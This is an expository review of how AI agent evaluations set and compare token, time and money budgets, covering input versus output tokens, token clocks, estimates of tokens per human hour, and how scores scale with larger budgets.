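A limit on each response is much looser than a limit on the whole attempt, because an agent can write many responses in one attempt. The software that runs a model as an agent, known as a harness, sends the model its task, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three harnesses and points out that a shared limit per response does not equalise total token use, since the harnesses call the model different numbers of times. On one set of very hard questions, 13.0% of the analysed wrong answers from OpenCode involved an exhausted budget, compared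 with none of those from ZeroClaw.

Counting input tokens makes an even bigger difference. At each step, an agent usually rereads the conversation so far. Suppose it makes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by the model and half returned by tools. Ignoring the original instructions, the totals are

output = 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens

input = 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 1,225,000 tokens

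About 98% of this agent's tokens are input. At 50 tokens a second, writing the output takes a little over 8 minutes. Dividing all 1.25 million tokens by the same speed would give almost 7 hours, which is far too long because models read text much faster than they write it. Because input can make up so much of the total, a budget of a million tokens can allow very different amounts of work depending on whether input counts toward it.

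### How evaluators choose a cap

Evaluators who want to find out what a model can do usually set the token cap so high that few attempts reach it. METR intended its early limit of 2 million tokens per attempt to be too high to matter. MathArena lets each model use as many tokens as its provider permits.

A generous limit can become too restrictive as models improve. In September 2025, MathArena allowed 20 tool calls for each problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. That was more than enough for the models of the time. A few months later, a user suggested that the limit was holding back some open models, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that these models often used nearly 20 calls. Raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%. Closed models gained less because they had kept more closely to the instruction to use at most 20 calls.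 The original limit was fair in that every model had the same resources, but it tested whether models could solve the problems in 20 calls, which was not what MathArena wanted to know.

Attempts can also hit a limit because of a technical fault. Claude Opus 4.6 often reached its provider's maximum of 128,000 tokens on hard competition problems, but rarely did after MathArena turned on an outdated setting. With the GLM models, a server between MathArena and the model cut off requests that had been idle for several minutes, which imposed a time limit MathArena had not chosen. Evaluators should therefore report what share of attempts ended at a cap, and look at some of those attempts before concluding that the problems were too hard.

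Other evaluators want the limit to affect results. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the time limit to study its effect, and made the tasks small enough to finish within the shortest limit. They decided against limiting steps because a step could be anything from reading a file to training a model. They also decided against limiting tokens because most of an attempt's time is spent running code, which a token cap would not restrict.

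Open-ended tasks need some cap because there is always more an agent could do. When MathArena asked four agents to write a blog post about mathematical AI, it gave each one 48 hours and $500.

### From tokens to minutes

The time a model needs to write a given number of tokens is

generation time = output tokens ÷ tokens per second

A budget of 81,920 output tokens is five times the default in the Soohak study. Using all of it takes 1,638 seconds (about 27 minutes) at 50 tokens a second, but 645 seconds (about 11 minutes) at 127 tokens a second. The same model could write the same text at either speed.

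Real speeds differ by at least this much. One of MathArena's leaderboards from early 2026 lists average output tokens and average times, and dividing one by the other gives an effective speed for each model:

| Model | Output tokens | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25,943 | 3 min 43 s | 116 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 85,749 | 16 min 48 s | 85 |
| GLM 5.1 | 37,357 | 10 min 3 s | 62 |
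| GPT-5.4 | 34,083 | 10 min 53 s | 52 |
| GLM 5 | 32,780 | 18 min 51 s | 29 |

Step 3.5 Flash generated more than twice as many tokens as GLM 5 but finished sooner. GLM 5.1 generated slightly more tokens than its predecessor, GLM 5, in about half the time.

A model's speed depends on its size, the chips it runs on and how many other users share them. The provider can change the last two without changing the model. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It therefore warns that its times reflect the conditions during testing. METR leaves out its agents' exact times for much the same reason.

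### Time without tokens

A token count does not include the time tools take to run. A long-running program can add a lot of time, and so can small delays when an agent takes many steps. In the standard software for testing computer-use agents, each mouse click or key press takes two to three seconds, mostly because of a fixed wait that gives the application time to respond.

An agent can use fewer tokens and still take longer. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. At low effort, it averaged 1,598 tokens and 492 seconds per task. At medium effort, it averaged 4,125 tokens but took 268 seconds. At low effort, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, so it needed 56 calls per task instead of about 33. It also scored much lower.

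Zhou and colleagues found the same mismatch in mathematics in October 2026. They ran the model Qwen3.5-27B on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, once with no tools and once inside OpenCode. With OpenCode it used 24.6% fewer output tokens but took 49.6% longer, so it averaged about half as many output tokens per second (0.754 ÷ 1.496). In another comparison, Gemma-4-31B-IT produced more output tokens inside ZeroClaw than on its own, yet finished sooner. Estimating time from tokens would have put both pairs in the wrong order. The times include waiting for the model and scheduling as well as running tools, so tools may not explain the whole difference.

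### A token is not a fixed amount of work

Even if every model ran at the same speed, equal token budgets would not let them do equal amounts of work. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same proof may take 1,000 tokens in one model and 1,200 in another. They also do different amounts of computation per token. The smallest model in Wiedmann and colleagues' study uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and the largest uses about 17 billion. As a rough rule, computation per token grows in proportion to the parameters used, so a token from the largest model takes between five and six times as much computation as one from the smallest.

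Some tokens also contribute far more to the answer than others. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined uses of the word "Wait" in one piece of model reasoning. Near the beginning, it introduced a check that caught a misreading of the problem. More than a thousand tokens later, another "Wait" led the model to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which wasted about 700 tokens.

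They then trained several models to leave out reasoning of the second kind. Before this training, the model Qwen-8B averaged 6,252 tokens per answer on four sets of mathematics problems and got 61.9% right. Afterwards it averaged 1,476 tokens and got 62.7% right. Since the retrained model solved just as many problems with less than a quarter of the tokens, most of the original tokens were probably unnecessary. This suggests that a given number of tokens does not represent a fixed amount of human work.

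Long attempts can be unproductive. When Zhou and colleagues ran Gemma on very hard questions with a harness called OpenClaw, the longest 10% of attempts accounted for 62.2% of all output and produced no correct answers. People can also waste time on hopeless approaches, but unlike the length of an hour, the work behind a token depends on the model that produced it.

The time people need for a task may still be statistically related to the number of tokens a model uses on it. Showing this would require measurements of particular models and tasks, since it doesn't follow from the definition of a token.

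### Equal time is not equal effort

An alternative to a token budget, which might seem fairer, is to give models the same number of hours as people. The best-known example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's two 4.5-hour sessions. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard but took up to three days on some problems. Keeping to the contestants' time limit was progress, and it made the result easier to compare with theirs.

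But the time limit did not restrict how much the systems could do at once. DeepMind described its system as exploring several possible solutions in parallel and combining them before answering. Suppose a system follows 1,000 lines of reasoning in parallel, each at 50 tokens a second. In 4.5 hours, each line produces 810,000 tokens, for a total of 810 million. The system has then done 4,500 hours of work, compared with a contestant's 4.5.

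Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, warned about this kind of comparison in Mastodon posts in July 2025. He imagined a team leader who gives human contestants several days per problem, lets all six work together, or hands in only the best of their solutions. A team that would not win bronze under the normal rules might then reach gold. Tao also imagined keeping the 4.5-hour session but putting the students in a machine that speeds up time, so that months or years pass for them. He advised against direct comparisons between AI systems, or between those systems and the contestants, unless the systems take a controlled test whose format their developers did not choose.

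His time machine describes well what parallel computing does to a time limit, but the comparison is imperfect because parallel work helps more with some problems than others. A thousand lines of reasoning can cover a thousand ideas, but one long argument may be as hard to divide among them as Cotra's example of debugging a single failing test.

A time limit can also be unfair between models. At the speeds in the MathArena table, Gemini 3.1 Pro could produce about 1.9 million tokens in a single line of reasoning over 4.5 hours, while GLM 5 could produce fewer than 500,000. Part of that gap comes from differences in the providers' equipment.

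OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows how far elapsed time and effort can diverge. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them were running throughout, the total is

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

or about 100 years for one agent running day and night. "Solved in under four days" is accurate, and it is the relevant figure for someone who needs an answer by Friday. It would be misleading next to the time a single mathematician had spent on the problem. The 880,000 hours can't be converted into a mathematician's working time either, because agents may wait for one another or repeat the same work, and an hour from a fast agent contains more tokens than an hour from a slow one. The most informative report gives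 both the elapsed time and the number of agents, just as a human baseline should give both wall-clock time and person-minutes.

### Token clocks

Some evaluators deliberately convert tokens into time at a fixed rate. Tang and colleagues do this to separate a model's decisions from the speed of its servers. Their benchmark can run on three clocks. The Wall Clock lets the game or website continue for as long as the model really takes to respond. The Paused Clock stops everything while the model thinks. The Token Clock moves the simulated world forward according to how many tokens the model generates:

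delay = tokens generated ÷ 64 tokens per simulated second

Gemini 3.8 Flash's late Gomoku move took 1,501 tokens. At the Token Clock's rate of 64 tokens a second, the move would have taken 23.5 seconds. It actually took 12.5 seconds because the servers produced about 120 tokens a second. Tang and colleagues chose the rate of 64 because it roughly matches practical speeds and leaves room for an action and a sentence or two of reasoning each second.

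The choice of clock changes the results considerably. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks on the Paused Clock, 30% on the Token Clock and 14% on the Wall Clock. Two models built for fast live interaction ranked third and joint fourth of six on the Wall Clock but came last on the Token Clock, which suggests that their Wall Clock ranks were partly due to fast servers. The token rate also affects the results. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 44% of tasks at 64 tokens a second and 30% at 32.

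Aggarwal and colleagues use a different rate, and they add the time that the computer spends carrying out actions:

estimated time = recorded environment time + tokens generated ÷ 100

In their measurements, Claude Opus 5 at low effort was slightly faster than GPT-6 Astra at low effort, taking 85.9 seconds per task against 89.5. But it generated 1,795 tokens to Astra's 1,579, and at the common rate Astra's estimated time is shorter. This supports their point that Astra works more economically, but it doesn't show how long a user would wait. Astra's estimate is about 30 seconds, made up of an average of 13.8 seconds of environment time and 15.8 seconds to generate its tokens at the common rate. That is about a third of the time it took.

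Both rates are conventions. A thousand tokens count as 15.6 seconds in one study and 10 in the other, and neither is wrong, because a rate only has to be the same for every model in a study. A fixed rate lets researchers compare how models behave under time pressure, and lets others repeat the test years later on faster hardware. However, it favours models that produce few tokens and do a lot of computation per token, and it can't be applied to models whose providers don't report token counts. Tang and colleagues left two models out of this comparison because their token counts weren't reported.

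A token clock also can't time people, because they produce no tokens. Tang and colleagues had 27 people attempt the same tasks in real time, and those results can be compared only with the models' results on the Wall Clock. People completed 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent, but only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Running the models on the Token Clock would have changed their scores without establishing how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought.

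## How many tokens correspond to an hour of human work

Estimates of how many tokens correspond to an hour of human work range from 6,000 to several million. They vary partly because tasks and models differ, and partly because researchers count different tokens and time different people.

### A hundred tokens a minute

The lowest estimate, about 6,000 tokens an hour, comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week. His table rounds these figures to powers of ten: hundreds of tokens for a few minutes, thousands for half an hour, tens of thousands for half a working day, hundreds of thousands for a week and millions for several months.

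Aschenbrenner suggests thinking of each GPT-4 token as a word in the inner monologue of someone working on a problem. He did not measure how many tokens correspond to an hour of human work, but the analogy was good enough for his purpose of showing how much more a model might do if it could reason for longer than a few hundred tokens.

The speed of inner speech is a poor basis for comparing people with models. At 100 tokens a minute, the Soohak study's default limit of 16,384 tokens per problem would equal 2 hours and 44 minutes of thought. Over 79 problems, that comes to about 216 hours, almost ten times the 22.5 person-hours that each human team had. But this result depends entirely on a guess about inner speech, and mathematicians also think in pictures or stare at a diagram for ten minutes without putting anything into words.

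### Fifty problems from Project Euler

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, measured the relationship on real problems to test an idea that the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed at a workshop in September 2025. Gowers described finding a proof as a search. He suggested that the expected time an AI system needs to find a proof of length n, g(n), grows much faster with n than the expected time a research mathematician needs, f(n). An AI system could then be far faster than any person on short proofs but slower on long ones.

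Gowers did not specify the two functions. Holmes and Schmitt tested a power law:

t_machine = a · t_human^b

The constant a accounts for the difference in basic speed. If b is above 1, the machine's effort grows faster than the human's as problems get harder, as Gowers expected. If b is exactly 1, an hour of human work corresponds to a fixed number of tokens.

A toy model shows where such a law might come from. With A possible symbols at each of N steps, a blind search must check about A^N candidate proofs. Good judgement rules most of them out, which has the same effect as shortening the proof from N steps to pN. The human search then takes A^(p_human·N) checks and the machine's takes A^(p_machine·N), so b = p_machine ÷ p_human. If p_human is 0.10 and p_machine is 0.15, b is 1.5.

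The data came from MathArena's tests on problems from the Project Euler website. They cover 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations at 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. Project Euler records how long after publication each user submits a correct answer. For the human time, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest solutions, since slower users may have started later.

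They measured the machine's effort in generated tokens, including reasoning tokens:

t_machine = tokens generated in all attempts ÷ number of correct attempts

If a model makes two correct attempts of 30,000 and 40,000 tokens and two wrong ones of 80,000 and 100,000, it uses 250,000 ÷ 2 = 125,000 tokens per correct answer. The correct attempts alone average only 35,000. Leaving out the failures would make a model that guesses at one plan at the start of each run look more efficient than it is, because the tokens used on wrong guesses wouldn't count. The median failed attempt also used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

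Holmes and Schmitt fitted the law separately for each of 25 configurations, using only the problems that the configuration solved in at least half of its attempts. They left out the 26th because MathArena had tested it on only seven especially hard problems.

### Ten times the time, 4.4 times the tokens

The fitted b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations, the opposite of what Gowers predicted. The other five were all agents that run a model within a longer solving procedure, such as one with retries, and each of their fits used at most 17 problems.

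For GPT-5.4, b is 0.644, so it uses 10^0.644, or about 4.4, times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. The table gives b for the four strongest models without such a procedure, along with token counts calculated from the fitted a and b.

| Model | b | Tokens for a 6-minute problem | Tokens for a 1-hour problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.813 | 9,600 | 62,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.722 | 17,000 | 89,000 |
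| GPT-5.4 | 0.644 | 13,000 | 59,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22,000 | 64,000 |

On one-hour problems, the models need roughly 10 to 15 times Aschenbrenner's 6,000 tokens. The rate per human hour depends on the length of the problem. GPT-5.4 uses the equivalent of 133,000 tokens per human hour on six-minute problems and 59,000 on one-hour problems, so applying the six-minute rate to one-hour problems would overestimate token use by more than a factor of two.

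The models' ranking also changes with problem length. GPT-5.2 uses the fewest tokens of the four on six-minute problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most, but on one-hour problems they use about the same number.

### How far the Project Euler result reaches

Some of the pattern may reflect programming speed rather than mathematical search. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem combines a mathematical idea with a program that computes the answer. A person might think for 30 minutes and program for two hours, while a model might think for 45 minutes and program for 15. The model would then finish in one hour instead of two and a half, despite being slower at the mathematics.

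They also suspect that models check too much on easy problems. A fixed amount of checking would lower b even if the rest of the work took a constant number of tokens per human minute. Suppose a model needs 1,000 tokens per human minute, plus 20,000 tokens of checking on every problem. A 10-minute problem then takes 30,000 tokens and a 100-minute problem takes 120,000, which is four times as many, so b would be about 0.6. It isn't clear how large this effect is on Project Euler, where even the easy problems are fairly hard.

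The filter probably lowers b as well. Short problems nearly always stay in the fit, but a long one stays only if it happens to be manageable for the model. For GPT-5.4, lowering the required success rate from 50% to 25% raises b from 0.644 to 0.752, although this can add at most three problems. Raising the requirement to 75% lowers b to 0.510. All three values are below 1, so the filter alone doesn't explain the result. But Holmes and Schmitt can't remove the filter entirely, because a problem with no correct attempts has an infinite cost per correct answer.

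The power law can't continue indefinitely either if GPT-5.4's success rate keeps falling as the study found, by roughly half for every additional 4.07 hours of human time. The model would then need about two attempts per correct answer on a 4-hour problem and about 900 on a 40-hour one, while the power law predicts that total tokens would rise only 4.4 times. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than about four hours, so the study can't show which trend stops holding first. It is good evidence against Gowers's hypothesis on problems that models can usually solve, but it doesn't settle the hypothesis for the rest.

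The human times are the weakest part of this comparison. On a typical problem, the fastest solver took about 16 minutes, the five fastest averaged 26 minutes and the 50 fastest averaged 3 hours and 15 minutes. The models' token counts stay the same, so using the 50 fastest solvers instead of the single fastest cuts the number of tokens per human hour by a factor of about 12. Much of the longer time may be delay before people started. The exponent changes less, falling from 0.669 to 0.472 for GPT-5.4.

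Some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, which would shorten the human times, especially on recent problems. People could also submit another answer if the site rejected their first, while most model configurations gave one final answer with no feedback. Human time predicts the tokens for any one problem only moderately well, accounting for 54% of the variation in GPT-5.4's token use on a logarithmic scale.

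### The cheapest success

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares human time with tokens on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag security exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. For each task, AISI plots the human time against the fewest tokens that any observed agent needed to succeed. The data come from 20 models on the software tasks and 11 on the security tasks.

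AISI finds that longer tasks need more tokens even in the successful run that used the fewest. It takes this as a sign that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, since wasteful runs can't explain the trend. Using the lowest count is a sensible way to remove some of the waste, but that count depends on how many successful runs there are. If agents solve a short task 50 times and a long one once, the short task is more likely to have a run that used unusually few tokens. This makes token use seem to rise more steeply with task length than it does. Leaving out tasks that no agent solved probably makes the rise look flatter, for the same reason as in the Project Euler study.

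AISI reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. In the same footnote, it summarises the costs as thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These two statements don't fit together. Going from a thousand tokens for a minute to a million for an hour requires an exponent of

log(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ log(60) = 3 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 1.7

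and going from a million for an hour to a billion for a 40-hour week requires about 1.9. Reading the words generously doesn't remove the problem. Even 9,000 tokens for a minute and only 1 million for an hour would give 1.15.

The reverse calculation shows how large the gap is. Starting from 5,000 tokens for a minute, exponents of 0.7 and 1.0 give

| Human time | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 | AISI's summary |
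|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 5,000 | Thousands |
| 1 hour | 88,000 | 300,000 | Millions |
| 40 hours | 1.2 million | 12 million | Billions |

AISI describes the work behind the fit as forthcoming, so the discrepancy remains. One guess is that the exponent describes the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the summary describes what agents typically need. AISI's experiments with larger token budgets give this some support. Allowing 20 times as many tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% time horizon on security tasks about sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5.

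The figure for an hour is the most believable of the three. A simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. Until AISI publishes the fit, neither the exponent nor the summary is a reliable basis for estimating how many tokens a week's work would need.

### Which tokens are in the count

Holmes and Schmitt count only generated tokens, whereas AISI's budgets generally include everything the model reads. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap between tens of thousands of tokens per hour and millions.

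*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes one successful run in which an agent made 153 requests to its model. The agent sent the conversation with each request, and it grew to as many as 164,000 tokens. The model typically had to process only about 2,900 tokens afresh per request, and each reply was a few hundred tokens. For a rough calculation, we can assume an average request of 82,000 tokens, including 2,900 to process afresh, and an average reply of 300.

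A fourth way of counting gives tokens different weights. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study that gives each agent a budget of 5 million tokens, counts an output token twice and a cached input token, one whose processing the provider can reuse, as a tenth. Other input tokens count once. The same run then has four different sizes:

| What counts | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Generated tokens only | 46,000 |
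| Generated and newly read tokens | 490,000 |
| Weighted count | 1.7 million |
| Everything, including re-read conversation | 12.6 million |

If this task took a person an hour, the same agent run could give an exchange rate anywhere from 46,000 to 12.6 million tokens per hour, depending on how tokens are counted. Generated tokens are the closest to Aschenbrenner's idea of thought, and the weighted count is closer to what the run costs. The full count is useful for checking whether an agent stayed within a token budget that includes input, but it is a poor measure of work because most of it is the same text counted repeatedly.

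The choice of which tokens to count also changes the exponent relating tokens to human time. The agent in the earlier example made 50 calls, generated 25,000 tokens and read 1,225,000. If a task twice as long needs 100 calls, the agent generates 50,000 tokens and reads 4,950,000. Generated tokens double, for an exponent of 1, while input tokens roughly quadruple, for an exponent of about 2. Two researchers with the same runs could therefore report that token use grows in proportion to human time or roughly with its square.

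This growth slows once the software starts shortening the conversation. McFadyen and colleagues replace earlier turns with a summary when the conversation passes 130,000 tokens. After that, each call reads a limited number of tokens, and total input grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. The exponent can therefore differ between short and long tasks even if the model works the same way on both. Anyone estimating tokens per human hour should state whether the figure includes input, cached input and failed attempts.

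### Predicting the cost of one task

A trend across many tasks can still be a poor guide to any one of them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They grouped the benchmark's estimated human times into three categories: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour.

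Problems estimated to take people longer used more tokens on average, but the relationship was weak. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32. About 7% of the problems labelled under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem labelled over an hour, and 11% of the longest problems used fewer than the average short one. Measured times might predict tokens somewhat better than these broad estimates.

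Each model would need its own tokens-per-hour rate in any case. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The ranking by token use stayed much the same on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so the difference can't come from some models persisting with problems that others solved easily.

The number of tokens a model uses can vary widely between runs on the same problem. Of four runs, the one with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one with the fewest, and the largest differences reached a factor of 30. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, and in the runs with more tokens the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Treating a longer run as equivalent to more human hours would therefore count this repetition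 as useful work.

Bai and colleagues also had the models inspect each problem and predict their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and the predictions were consistently too low.

### Reasoning tokens and response times

Psychologists have compared tokens with human time on much smaller tasks, where they can time each answer. The best-known study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, found that the length of a model's reasoning predicts how long people take, both across problems of the same type and across types. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and the most demanding was a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

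A correlation like this can arise just because longer questions take people more time to read and may lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on questions that ask for the most plausible explanation. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time, so length alone could account for about 45% of the variation in response time. Human times and reasoning tokens were still clearly related after the effect of length was removed from both, for example in the model GPT-OSS-120B.

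Human time and token use don't correspond on every kind of task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items based on made-up words. o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on the items that took people longer, but the results across models did not support a general correspondence.

Changing a model's reasoning-effort setting may not make its token use a better guide to how long people take. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that token use matched human times equally well at different settings, although it tested only two models from one family.

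None of this shows that people and models reason in the same way, since two different methods can both take longer on harder problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares their decisions on content moderation, warns that such correlations do not establish a connection between human and AI reasoning at the level of algorithms. These studies also time single questions, so they are weak evidence about work that takes people hours.

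### What a correlation permits

Suppose three problems take people 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and three models use these numbers of tokens:

| Model | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Y | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Z | 10,000 | 14,100 | 20,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, all three models' token use correlates perfectly with human time. But an hour corresponds to 60,000 tokens for X and 600,000 for Y, and Z has no constant rate because its token use grows with the square root of human time. A correlation shows that tokens and time rise together, but it doesn't give the rate, which is measured separately and applies to one model with one set of software on one kind of task.

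Estimating human time from a token count requires a curve fitted for that purpose, even when the relationship is well measured. GPT-5.4's curve predicts tokens from human time. Inverting it suggests that a problem needing ten times the tokens would take people 10^(1/0.644), or about 36 times, as long. A curve fitted to predict human time from tokens would have a slope of 0.541 ÷ 0.644 = 0.84 on the logarithmic scale, where 0.541 is the share of the variation that the original fit explains. It would predict that the problem takes people only about seven times as long. The estimates differ because the model uses many tokens on some problems for reasons unrelated to human time. Even the second curve applies only to problems similar to those used to fit it.

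The relationship between tokens and human time is more useful for planning an evaluation. If a model's token use rises with human time on a set of tasks, evaluators can expect a fixed token budget to cut off the longest tasks first, and can run a few of those before choosing the budget. They can also use token counts to find tasks whose human times look wrong, such as a task listed at five minutes on which every model uses as many tokens as it does on two-hour tasks. Such a mismatch is a reason to check the human time, which may turn out to be right.

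Converting a model's result into human hours is more defensible when the conversion is based on matching scores. METR (2026) describes a measure of how long people need to reach the score an agent reaches with a given budget. Suppose an agent with 1 million tokens matches the score people reach in two hours, and with 2 million tokens matches the score they reach in two and a half. The first million tokens then correspond to two human hours on that task, and the second million to only half an hour. This measure requires human scores at several working times, which few studies collect.

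## Comparing scores across budgets and in money

Whether a model outscores a human team can depend on the model's token budget. For example, a team might solve 20% of a set of problems, while a model solves 15% of them with about 16,000 tokens per problem and 22% with about 82,000.

### How much a larger budget adds

That example uses an invented team but the model's real scores. Son and colleagues gave two models three attempts at each of the 340 Soohak Challenge problems, with five times the usual token limit.

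| Model | Reasoning effort | Token limit | Pass@3 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No setting | 16,384 | 15.0% | 51 |
| Qwen3-235B | No setting | 81,920 | 22.4% | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medium | 16,384 | 18.5% | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 16,384 | 26.5% | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 81,920 | 29.7% | 101 |

Raising only the limit let Qwen3-235B solve 25 more problems. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 18.5% to 29.7%, mostly because of the effort setting, which added 27 problems at the old limit. The larger limit then added 11. The human teams worked on a different mix of 79 problems, so these scores can't show which teams the models would have overtaken.

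More reasoning did not improve every score. On the 99 Refusal problems, where the solver has to notice a flaw in the question, GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers fell from 60 to 52 at high effort and recovered only to 55 with the larger limit. Son and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a wider range of budgets. On its security tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A task that takes an expert eight hours is within that horizon only at the higher budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, they would double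 about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs more than the last. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

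Other benchmarks respond very differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones, averaging the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
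| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench scores level off most clearly, since 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The software benchmarks are weaker evidence of levelling off because their typical budgets were already large and were less than doubled. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The average gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because gains varied between models by nearly as much as the average itself.

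McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test for whether a score has levelled off. They compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

remaining growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as a plateau. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million has a remaining growth of 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points, so it could probably score well above 43% with more tokens. If it had scored 42.8% with 5 million, the result would be about 0.7, and extra tokens would hardly matter.

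A plateau can also come from how evaluators run the test. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, across ten leading models, longer runs stopped helping after a point. It also found that parallel attempts helped less than they could have, because the models often failed to pick out their own correct answer.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half of the attempts, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. This matters for comparisons with people because a person who submits one answer without feedback is taking a harder test, however much time they have.

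### Why people need a curve too

A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from long runs by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. If five attempts succeed after 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 million tokens, the success rate is 20% at 1 million, 60% at 5 million and 100% at 30 million. Evaluators therefore don't need separate runs for each budget.

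People also do better with more time, so comparing a model's whole curve with a single human score can be misleading. The standard example is RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks from 2024, where the leader changed with the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

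Those agents are long out of date, and their successors can use much longer runs. Measuring people at several time limits is still useful, because someone who has matched a model after an hour may be about to overtake it or may have run out of ideas.

The cheapest way to get a human curve is to log people's progress during one long session, but METR points out that someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who expects to work for a day. A researcher with eight hours might spend the first two reading and have nothing to show for them, even though they could have produced a decent answer in a two-hour session. Ideally, both people and agents should know their budget and the scoring rule before they start. METR says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice, so organisers could test it by giving a few people the shorter session.

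### The expenditure horizon

Tokens and hours can't share an axis, but both cost money. An invented example shows what dollar curves can reveal:

| Money spent | Agent's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 45 | 15 |
| $500 | 55 | 55 |
| $2,000 | 60 | 85 |

The agent scores higher than the person at $100 but lower at $2,000. The curves cross at $500, which METR calls the agent's expenditure horizon. An employer would do better with the agent below that budget and with the person above it.

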